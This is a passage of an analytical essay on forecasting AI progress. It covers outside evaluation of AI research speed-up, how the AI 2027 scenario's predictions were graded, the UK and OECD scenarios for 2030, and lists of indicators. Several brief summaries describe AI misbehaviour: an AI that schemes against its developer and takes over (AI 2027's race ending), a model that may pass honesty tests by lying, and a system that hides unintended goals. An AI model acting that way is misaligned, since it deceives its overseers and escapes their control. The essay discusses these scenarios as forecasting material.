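Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews with Field and colleagues, half thought developers would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth thought developers would release them. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a more loosely worded expectation.) The most common reasons for expecting secrecy were that developers would want to stay ahead of competitors and save scarce computing power for research. But developers also have reasons to release the models, because they need revenue to keep raising money from investors and holding back a product is expensive.

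Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing when METR examined it, and investors may like to hear that research is accelerating. But the same news may bring regulation, and developers have reason to avoid admitting that a safety threshold has been crossed. A planner therefore can't correct for bias just by lowering every reported figure.

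One proposed remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. Anthropic committed in September to doing this with people from several organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to employees' access. This would go further than METR's investigation, in which the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

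METR's work did not fulfil this commitment. It was separate and had begun well before, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In early November, he still described the embedded evaluators as part of a commitment and reported no results from them. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

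Giving evaluators access won't inform the public if the developer controls what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic's redactions left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The danger of speeding up other developers is a reasonable ground for keeping research methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a yes-or-no verdict on whether a threshold has been crossed. Evaluators should therefore secure the right to publish that verdict before they start work.

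## AI 2027: a scenario with dated milestones

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence. They attached dates and numbers to the story so that people could later check who had been right.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

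The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that is a few months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. AI 2027 expresses this help as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
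|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good at research engineering as the best humans | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a **superhuman coder**, which does the best human coder's job faster and cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | A **superhuman AI researcher** can do all the cognitive work of AI research | 25 |
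| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people | 50 |

A **superintelligent AI researcher**, vastly better than the best human researcher, arrives in November, and **artificial superintelligence**, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December.

The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. Partly because experiments also need computing power, the multiplier is just 4 in March, even though OpenBrain's AI workforce then equals 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

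AI 2027 dates each milestone after the first by estimating how long people would need to reach it without AI, then adjusting for how much AI speeds up the work. For example, if people alone would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, and AI made the work ten times as fast on average, the step would take about five months, as it does in the scenario.

By September 2027, Agent-4 has goals that conflict with OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme against the company. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company reins it in and builds systems that people can oversee. The race ending was written first, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

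### One story, many possible dates

The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, but their median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo's median was close to the story's timeline when the team began writing but had moved later by publication, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 44% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the milestone has a 77% chance of not arriving by the end of 2027.

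AI 2027 also treats the pace of events as uncertain. It says the progress it describes during 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. FutureSearch, which co-authored the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

Adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true as written. Twenty independent details that are each 90% likely have a 12% chance of all being right. Lifland accepts this trade-off because a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely.

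### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the group that Kokotajlo directs, gives each quantity a pace, which amounts to

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it

One such quantity is the leading developer's valuation. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave the official grade as 44%. Because the periods are so short, the result can be anywhere from 28% to 49%, depending on which days in June and October are used. Lifland added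 that valuations had since caught up and were about on trend, so the grade for a single quantity can change a great deal within months.

Other results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The speed-up of AI research was furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted pace, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They think the speed-up has grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

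The overall result was about 65%. This is an average taken first within categories and then across categories, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A simple average of all the predictions would have been 75%.

In April 2025, AI 2027 placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months away. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 and 32 months become about 32 and 49, which moves the rise to between December 2027 and May 2029. The AI 2027 team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

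In their August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for their projections. The rise in this estimate does not mean that AI progress had sped up by the same amount, because they had dropped some old predictions where reality had fallen well short, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also acknowledged some misses. For example, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 in the scenario, but they saw no sign that this had happened.

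### How the median dates moved

The AI 2027 team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In July 2025 the team revised its forecasting model, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder 18 months later. The team later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder. An AI developer has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

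AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, mainly because new METR results had persuaded them that the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Revenue growth supported earlier dates too, as Anthropic's coding product had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

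The August update moved the dates only slightly earlier but relied less on time horizons. Its preferred method was now to extrapolate the coding speed-up, meaning how much faster AI makes a developer's software engineers, and it added revenue as a third method.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published its newest update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier, as the most influential new evidence behind such changes of mind.

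METR's central estimates imply that AI had raised Anthropic's overall pace of progress to about 1.7 times its previous level. If algorithms account for half of progress, as the scenario assumes, AI would have multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by about 2.4 (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026, so Anthropic would be slightly ahead of the scenario. But METR's lower estimate, which includes models from other developers, gives a multiplier of only about 1.6, below OpenBrain's.

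In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because METR largely confirmed what the developers had been saying.

### Sensitivity to the curve

A small change in the assumed growth curve can move the projected dates by more than a year. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of roughly 70 minutes in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working year in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches that length in May 2028 and would exceed any finite length by June 2029. The data so far are not enough to determine which curve is right.

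Lifland and colleagues concede that disagreement about this shape can lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need. This is why they added the other methods. In the simplest version of their preferred one, the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If the speed-up is u today, must reach U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

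D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. These give 21 months, or May 2028. That date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

| Present coding speed-up | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study, which METR considers biased downward | May 2029 |
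| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff in April 2026 | September 2027 |

All three methods gave Kokotajlo much the same date, which he found reassuring. But he chose the inputs to each, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors admit they may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

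Developers can also influence two of the three methods. The speed-up estimates draw on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors reply correctly that a constant bias would not change the growth rate, but it would change the starting point. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog trusts revenue least, because it includes pilot projects and purchases that suppliers finance.

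Naam makes a more basic objection. In the scenario, by March 2027 AI can complete software tasks that would take people years, with 80% reliability. Naam calculated that the task length at the same reliability for OpenAI's internal work was about 16 minutes, and that it had grown far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario's curve. AI 2027's original forecast allowed for a gap between METR's tasks and real work, but Naam's data suggest that the gap is widening, which would be a serious problem for any forecast based on the METR trend.

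### Authors who grade their own scenario

AI 2027's authors decide which of its predictions to grade, how to weigh them and what counts as the original prediction. For time horizons, the result depended on the last choice. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown in the graph they first published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected curve from their 2025 model.

They disclosed both figures, published a spreadsheet of their grades and chose a method of averaging that made the scenario look less accurate. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post by an outsider, was more generous, finding that real events were only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. So there is little sign that the forecasters inflated their own grades. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend independent testing of influential forecasting models, including comparisons with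 outcomes, so someone without a stake in the scenario should do the next grading.

Some of the most important claims can't be graded. In the scenario, Agent-3 passes honesty tests in areas where researchers can check the answers, but nobody knows whether it has become honest or better at lying. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can score such claims about a model's goals as they would a benchmark.

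### What early accuracy can show

A vivid story can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. A commenter on Second Thoughts argues that *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the first, AI advances much as usual until early 2027, and in the second, it transforms everything within months. Being right about the first doesn't show that the second will follow. *AI 2027* similarly says that its predictions up to 2026 rest largely on extending existing trends and that those for 2027 are much less certain.

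This limits how much a planner can learn from a pace of 65% or 75%. Growing revenue and longer time horizons, like rising ARC-AGI-3 scores, are mainly evidence against a slowdown and do little to distinguish continued progress from take-off.

A joint article describes the common ground between *AI 2027* and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies. Second Thoughts argues that two such views hardly differ in their predictions until a strong form of AGI exists. Lifland disagrees and expects a good deal of evidence for one or the other before then, but he worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be obviously decisive.

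The multiplier is the best candidate for such evidence. In the scenario it is 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June, and a tenfold speed-up by that summer is unlikely if present trends merely continue. Critics can also make dated predictions, so that either side can be proved wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving by the end of 2027.

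But dates also encourage people to read a scenario as a forecast, and AI 2027 contributed to this. It called its story a "best guess" and named predictive accuracy as its goal, and Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast". It had no note near the top until November 2025 explaining that 2027 was its authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. A government deciding when to act needs their full range of dates.

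Grading by pace also makes the scenario hard to refute, because a late milestone can always count as a slower version of the same scenario. At 75% of the original pace, the tenfold multiplier would arrive in early 2028 instead of June 2027. If it hadn't arrived by then, an even slower pace could still fit the scenario. AI 2027 should therefore state now how low the multiplier would have to be, and by what date, to justify abandoning the scenario.

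## Government scenarios for 2030: the United Kingdom and the OECD

*AI 2027* follows one path in detail, but a government needs several different scenarios to test whether a policy would hold up. The UK's Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice into policymaking, has published two sets of scenarios for 2030. Staff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published another set between the two.

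### How the first UK set was built

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as preparation for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The team worked quickly, consulted over 70 experts, and started from five "critical uncertainties", or factors that are very important to the future of AI and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

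For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, too many to write up. The team removed the self-contradictory ones, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

The method for removing contradictions is called morphological analysis. Instead of judging each complete combination, analysts take the outcomes two at a time and ask whether each pair could occur together. This grid is a made-up example with three uncertainties:

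| | Light adoption | Wide adoption | Few jobs lost | Many jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| **Fast AI progress** | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| **Light adoption** | | | Possible | Ruled out |
| **Wide adoption** | | | Possible | Possible |

Three uncertainties with two outcomes each give eight combinations. Four of these involve many jobs lost, and the two ruled-out pairs eliminate all of those except the one with fast progress and wide adoption. That leaves five combinations.

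Judging pairs saves more work as the number of uncertainties grows. Six uncertainties with five levels each would give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs to judge. But one overconfident judgment can remove many futures at once. For example, the UK later wrote up a future with slow AI progress and considerable job losses, which my grid excludes because of a rule that seems reasonable.

The vote produced these five scenarios:

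- **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** highly capable open-source models cause serious accidents and misuse.
- **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** capable but narrow systems, controlled by technology companies, start to replace workers.
- **AI "Wild West":** many moderately capable systems circulate, including tools made for malicious use.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** very general systems spread through the economy faster than anyone can evaluate them.
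- **AI Disappoints:** capabilities improve more slowly than expected, and investors look elsewhere.

The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable scenarios out of this set because it wanted to confront policymakers with problems. It also assumed no new UK policy, so that departments could add their own. The experts voted for variety as well. The number of bad outcomes in the set is therefore not evidence of how likely a bad outcome is.

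### The 2026 revision

By June 2026 the first set of scenarios was out of date. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without laying off many people. It also groups the scenarios by how fast AI improves. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks on the slowest trajectory, matches most humans at most tasks on the middle one, and outperforms experts at virtually all tasks on the fastest.

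Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for every uncertainty. A high score isn't necessarily good, since a 5 for displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
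| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

In Slow Burn, firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity, and a fall in AI share prices in 2028 holds back economic growth for a while. In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best commercial ones. Businesses and criminals both benefit from cheap AI.

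The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same level of AI capability. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, employment holds up and the economy booms. In the second, firms automate many jobs that can be done remotely, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Two US companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves the UK as a result.

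Take-Off resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*. AI speeds up its own development, the United States and China compete, and the leading system hides goals its developers never intended.

The capability scale has changed since 2023. The Government Office for Science explains that even a score of 1 now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1, yet in Slow Burn AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. The office lists continued improvement among its findings, and AI improves in all five of its scenarios.

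In both slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, while the decisive capabilities in Transformation Economy and Take-Off arrive from 2029. All of these scenarios therefore allow rapid progress in 2027, so another year of rising test scores would barely help planners distinguish between them. Planners may have to wait until 2028 or 2029 to do so using capability measures.

It is also unclear what counts as "continued" progress. An annex to the report says the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. Yet the report's introduction gives a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every three months. On the middle trajectory, AI completes tasks that would take a person a month or longer, and rarely makes errors. If "rarely" means an 80% success rate, METR's figures imply that AI would reach this level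 in about April 2030 with a seven-month doubling time, but about two years earlier, in mid-2028, with the four-month doubling time of the trend since 2023.

### Testing one policy against five futures

Officials are meant to use the scenarios to stress-test policies by asking how a policy would perform in each future, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. For example, they could test a department's hypothetical plan to retrain 50,000 displaced office workers a year for jobs integrating and checking AI systems.

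| Scenario | What happens to displaced workers | How the scheme performs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses are mostly in junior, routine roles, and few new AI jobs appear | Too large, with many places unfilled |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional services lay people off, and many take pay cuts | Heavily used, but there are too few well-paid jobs to train for |
| Augmented Growth | Many new jobs appear in AI integration and oversight | Works as planned |
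| Transformation Economy | Half find no new work, and new jobs require manual skill or human contact | Too small, and teaches the wrong skills |
| Take-Off | As above, and people approve AI recommendations they barely understand | Income support matters more than retraining |

The scheme works well in only one of the five scenarios. The department could improve it by paying for places as people need them instead of committing to 50,000, and by adding courses in care work and skilled trades, which would help in the two scenarios with the largest job losses. It could also check whether graduates find the jobs they trained for.

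The department can also use the test to decide which signals to watch. The scheme succeeds in Augmented Growth and fails in Transformation Economy, although AI is equally capable in both. Officials therefore could not tell from any benchmark which scenario was coming. They would need figures on hiring, dismissals and how much autonomy firms give to AI.

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the scenarios, including the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted them to examine its own strategies. Assuming that AI would be highly capable, the department focused on how the health system would deploy and govern it. It chose three scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off), extended them further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff and fairness. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics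 and people from the AI sector to check whether its versions were credible and complete.

The department simplified its exercise by dropping both slow scenarios, but this left out the important risk that AI falls short of expectations. For example, a health service might cut training places for radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans, then have too few radiologists if the technology disappoints. The case study also doesn't name any decision that the exercise changed, so it is better evidence that people use the scenarios than that the scenarios improve policy.

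In a small earlier study, a research company asked members of the public what they thought of the five futures in the 2023 set. Participants put safety ahead of capability and found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

### Four OECD scenarios tied to measures

The UK scores are not tied to measurements, so it is hard to say what evidence would show that a scenario was wrong. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, offers a more testable set. It concentrates on capability and describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It is based on a research review, interviews with nine experts and information available up to October 2025.

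Each scenario has a historical comparison. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at around 500 knots because flying faster was impractical. Antibiotic discovery slowed after its early successes. Computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate. These examples show that each pattern can happen, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

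The scenarios use the OECD's nine capability indicators, which AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed. Level 5 is roughly human-level performance.

| Capability | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
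| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The table shows the scores expected under each scenario. If experts raised the language score from 3 to 4, that would be evidence against a stall, but it wouldn't distinguish slower progress from continued progress, because both scenarios have the same language score. A 4 for creativity or memory would be more informative, because in the table AI reaches that level only if progress continues or accelerates.

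Five levels are too few to show gradual change. The length of the software tasks AI can complete could double several times without AI moving up a level. The paper also measures each scenario's change "from 2025" against scores that describe AI in late 2024.

The main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Because that may be wrong, Hobbs and colleagues add two variants to each. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory lags behind, which also holds back social interaction and problem solving. In "Digital-Only AI", robots barely improve. The AGI variant requires a 5 on all nine indicators, including the two for robotics, so it is harder to meet than definitions that cover only mental work.

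### The time horizons behind the scenarios

An annex gives each scenario a growth rule for time horizons. For software, the starting point is GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the horizon doubles every seven months if progress continues. (The annex also gives the figure as 217 minutes, apparently by misreading 2 hours 17 minutes.)

The paper gives the 50% horizons for software in its text but shows the 80% horizons only in a chart. I calculated the last column below by applying the same rules to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes.

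| Scenario | Growth rule | 50% horizon in mid-2030 | 80% horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then no growth | 4 hours | About 50 minutes |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 10 hours |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Between 4 and 5 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month |

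These are 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, while METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Their 24 days are therefore almost three and a half months of full-time work. Anyone who compares the two sets of figures without converting them will greatly underestimate what the OECD scenario implies.

The annex applies the same rules to six other kinds of task, with less data. In 2025, AI could complete computer-use tasks that take a person about 1.8 minutes. If progress continues, the paper projects that by 2030 AI will complete tasks that take a person over a month, which is more than a 24,000-fold increase. I would not put much weight on that figure. For driving, the paper projects that AI will go a day without human intervention whether progress continues or accelerates.

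The paper describes the 10% in the last scenario as "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the capabilities in Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027. If each took 3% less time, they would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, by 2037.

### Results since October 2025

Software horizons have grown faster than any of the four scenarios assumed. METR later remeasured GPT-5 on a larger set of tasks and put its 50% horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes. If the horizon grew from that figure in August 2025 at the OECD's rate for continued progress, it would reach 12 hours in August 2026, or only about two weeks sooner if progress accelerated. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

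This doesn't prove that progress is accelerating in the OECD's sense. METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 includes the roughly six and a half hours that continued progress would have produced by then. The two fastest scenarios also diverge slowly. After two years, the time horizon under accelerating progress is only about one and a half times as long as under continued progress, a smaller difference than METR's uncertainty about a single model.

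Some of the paper's other evidence is also out of date. It reports that AI solved 20% of FrontierMath problems in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra has since nearly saturated the hardest tier. It also cites, as evidence against acceleration, a trial in which AI tools failed to make experienced programmers more productive. That evidence is weaker now that METR has found progress speeding up at Anthropic. The paper did correctly predict that progress would be fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

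Developers have less direct influence over these scenarios than over a benchmark, because there is no ranking to win. But the horizons come from tests that developers can train for, and the UK report takes some of its evidence from company announcements. Its outside experts include Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. They also include Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, so the two sets of scenarios are not entirely independent.

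### Is "Progress Stalls" still plausible?

In the OECD's first scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. That is no longer plausible for software and mathematics. The scenario allows the time horizon on software tasks to double once more, to about seven hours on METR's larger collection of tasks. METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are well above that. These estimates are imprecise, but the large gains on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index also count against the scenario.

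Progress could still stall later. Hobbs and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau. Investment could collapse, or electricity and chips could run short. Robotics could also stall while other abilities improve, since the scores for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2 even in the Progress Slows scenario. The UK's decision to leave out a plateau therefore seems premature, especially for departments about to spend money on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

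A revised stall scenario should include a condition for ruling it out. For example, one could drop the scenario once models from two developers had more than doubled the best 80% software horizon from the end of 2026, measured on the same tasks. At a seven-month doubling time, this should take well under a year. If it hadn't happened after 18 months, a stall would become much more likely, unless developers were withholding their best models. The test also needs tasks long enough to measure the improvement.

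### Whether to put odds on scenarios

Neither the UK nor the OECD assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside its scope and argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by gathering more data or calculating probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues say that the future is too uncertain to assign them and that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions.

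The UK scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, because the real future may combine elements of several or move from one to another. Before assigning them probabilities that add up to 100%, a planner would have to define them more narrowly, for example by capability alone, and add an option for "none of these".

Data can reduce some of the uncertainty. A year of results made one of the OECD's four scenarios implausible in its original form. The OECD paper also roughly indicates likelihood. It reports that the performance the experts expected in 2030 matched the scenarios of slower or continued progress, though they considered a much wider range possible.

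The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, has its expert panel assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. A planner can then compare the cost of preparing for a scenario with the expected benefit, and update the probabilities as signals arrive. Others can also check over time how accurate the forecasters were.

A probability assigned to a scenario can look more certain than it is. A panel average of 20% might mean that everyone roughly agrees, or that a few members are almost sure of the scenario and the rest dismiss it. Officials may also prepare only for the most likely scenario, which scenario exercises are supposed to prevent.

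Even without stated probabilities, departments give weight to scenarios when they use them. A department that spends equal effort on five scenarios is treating them as equally important. When the Department of Health and Social Care dropped the two slow scenarios, it gave them no weight in that exercise, without having to justify a probability.

A planner often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose that keeping spare retraining capacity costs £50 million and would save £400 million if AI displaced workers on the scale of the Transformation Economy or Take-Off scenarios. The capacity is worth paying for if the chance of such displacement is above 12.5%, so officials who disagree about whether the chance is 20% or 40% can still agree to pay for it.

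## From signals to decisions: RAND's indicators and Steve Newman's list

The UK and OECD scenarios describe 2030 but offer little guidance on which observations would show that one of them was coming true. Steve Newman, who set out criteria for good milestones in 2023, addressed this problem in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025). He wrote a slow and a fast scenario in order to list what would tell them apart. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues link their indicators to disputes among forecasters and also ask what a government should do when an indicator changes.

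### Newman's two scenarios

Newman defines AGI as AI that could take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that don't exist yet. This standard is hard to meet because much economic activity is physical.

In his slow scenario, making models larger improves them less than it used to. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, keep setting records, but only on self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Problems that take people more than a few hours remain especially difficult for AI, and AI only about doubles the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs. By 2035, AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but the world works much as it did before.

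In the fast scenario, developers use machines to generate training data, so computing power can make up for shortages of data and talent. AI tools then run huge numbers of experiments, and the improvements compound. Even so, Newman could hardly imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Going from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and, by his count, one major breakthrough. He thought AGI would need several more breakthroughs, so he allowed at least twice as long.

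Newman thought the most important difference between the scenarios was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could see it, so he listed things the public could observe. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

| Sign of the fast path | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, possibly to superhuman scores on very hard tests | Yes. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
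| The same training methods work for tasks without clear right answers | Partly. METR finds models weaker at judgment than at coding |
| AI handles work that doesn't fit into a chat session | Partly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8% |
| Systems make fewer silly mistakes and resist tricks | Unclear. Most capability tests don't try to trick the model |
| People widely adopt agents that work independently for hours | Yes in software, less clearly elsewhere |
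| Users give AI longer and longer tasks | Yes at OpenAI, though most successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human help |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Yes, but much of the use may be occasional |
| A larger model brings broad improvement | Hard to confirm, because developers seldom disclose the size of their models |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes so far |
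| At least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models | Nothing as clear-cut |

The first row is the most impressive but probably the least informative. Newman's slow scenario also includes ever better results on FrontierMath, so a high score there hardly favours either scenario. The second and last rows distinguish the scenarios much better, but the evidence on them is mixed or missing.

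The slow scenario has still been wrong in some ways. Tasks longer than a few hours have not been a serious barrier, at least in software. METR's central estimate is that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which is close to the twofold gain for researchers in Newman's slow scenario. These are different quantities and the estimate is uncertain, but the slow scenario runs to 2035, so AI should not be near that scenario's limit in 2026. So far, AI seems to have the uneven abilities of the slow scenario but to be progressing at a pace closer to the fast one.

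One of Newman's signs was also misleading early on. He wrote that if OpenAI's FrontierMath results looked less impressive once details emerged, that would point to the slow path. Within weeks, Epoch AI explained how much access OpenAI had to the problems, and the results did look less impressive. But less than two years later, models had nearly saturated the test.

Readers of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the version of the post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether the list could miss a fast take-off. One commenter gave a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would be as useful to a developer as making its researchers work ten times faster. He thought developers could get there by scaling up existing methods, without the breakthroughs that Newman was watching for. Another replied that computing power and the judgment of senior researchers limit progress,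 so cheap engineering might at most double the pace. The first commenter estimated that 50 copies of a 2024 model, each running a quarter of the time, would cost about $400,000 a year, which a developer could easily afford. The evidence from Anthropic so far is consistent with the second commenter's limit, but also with an early stage of the faster path.

### RAND's three disputes and five indicators

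Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI dates to three questions.

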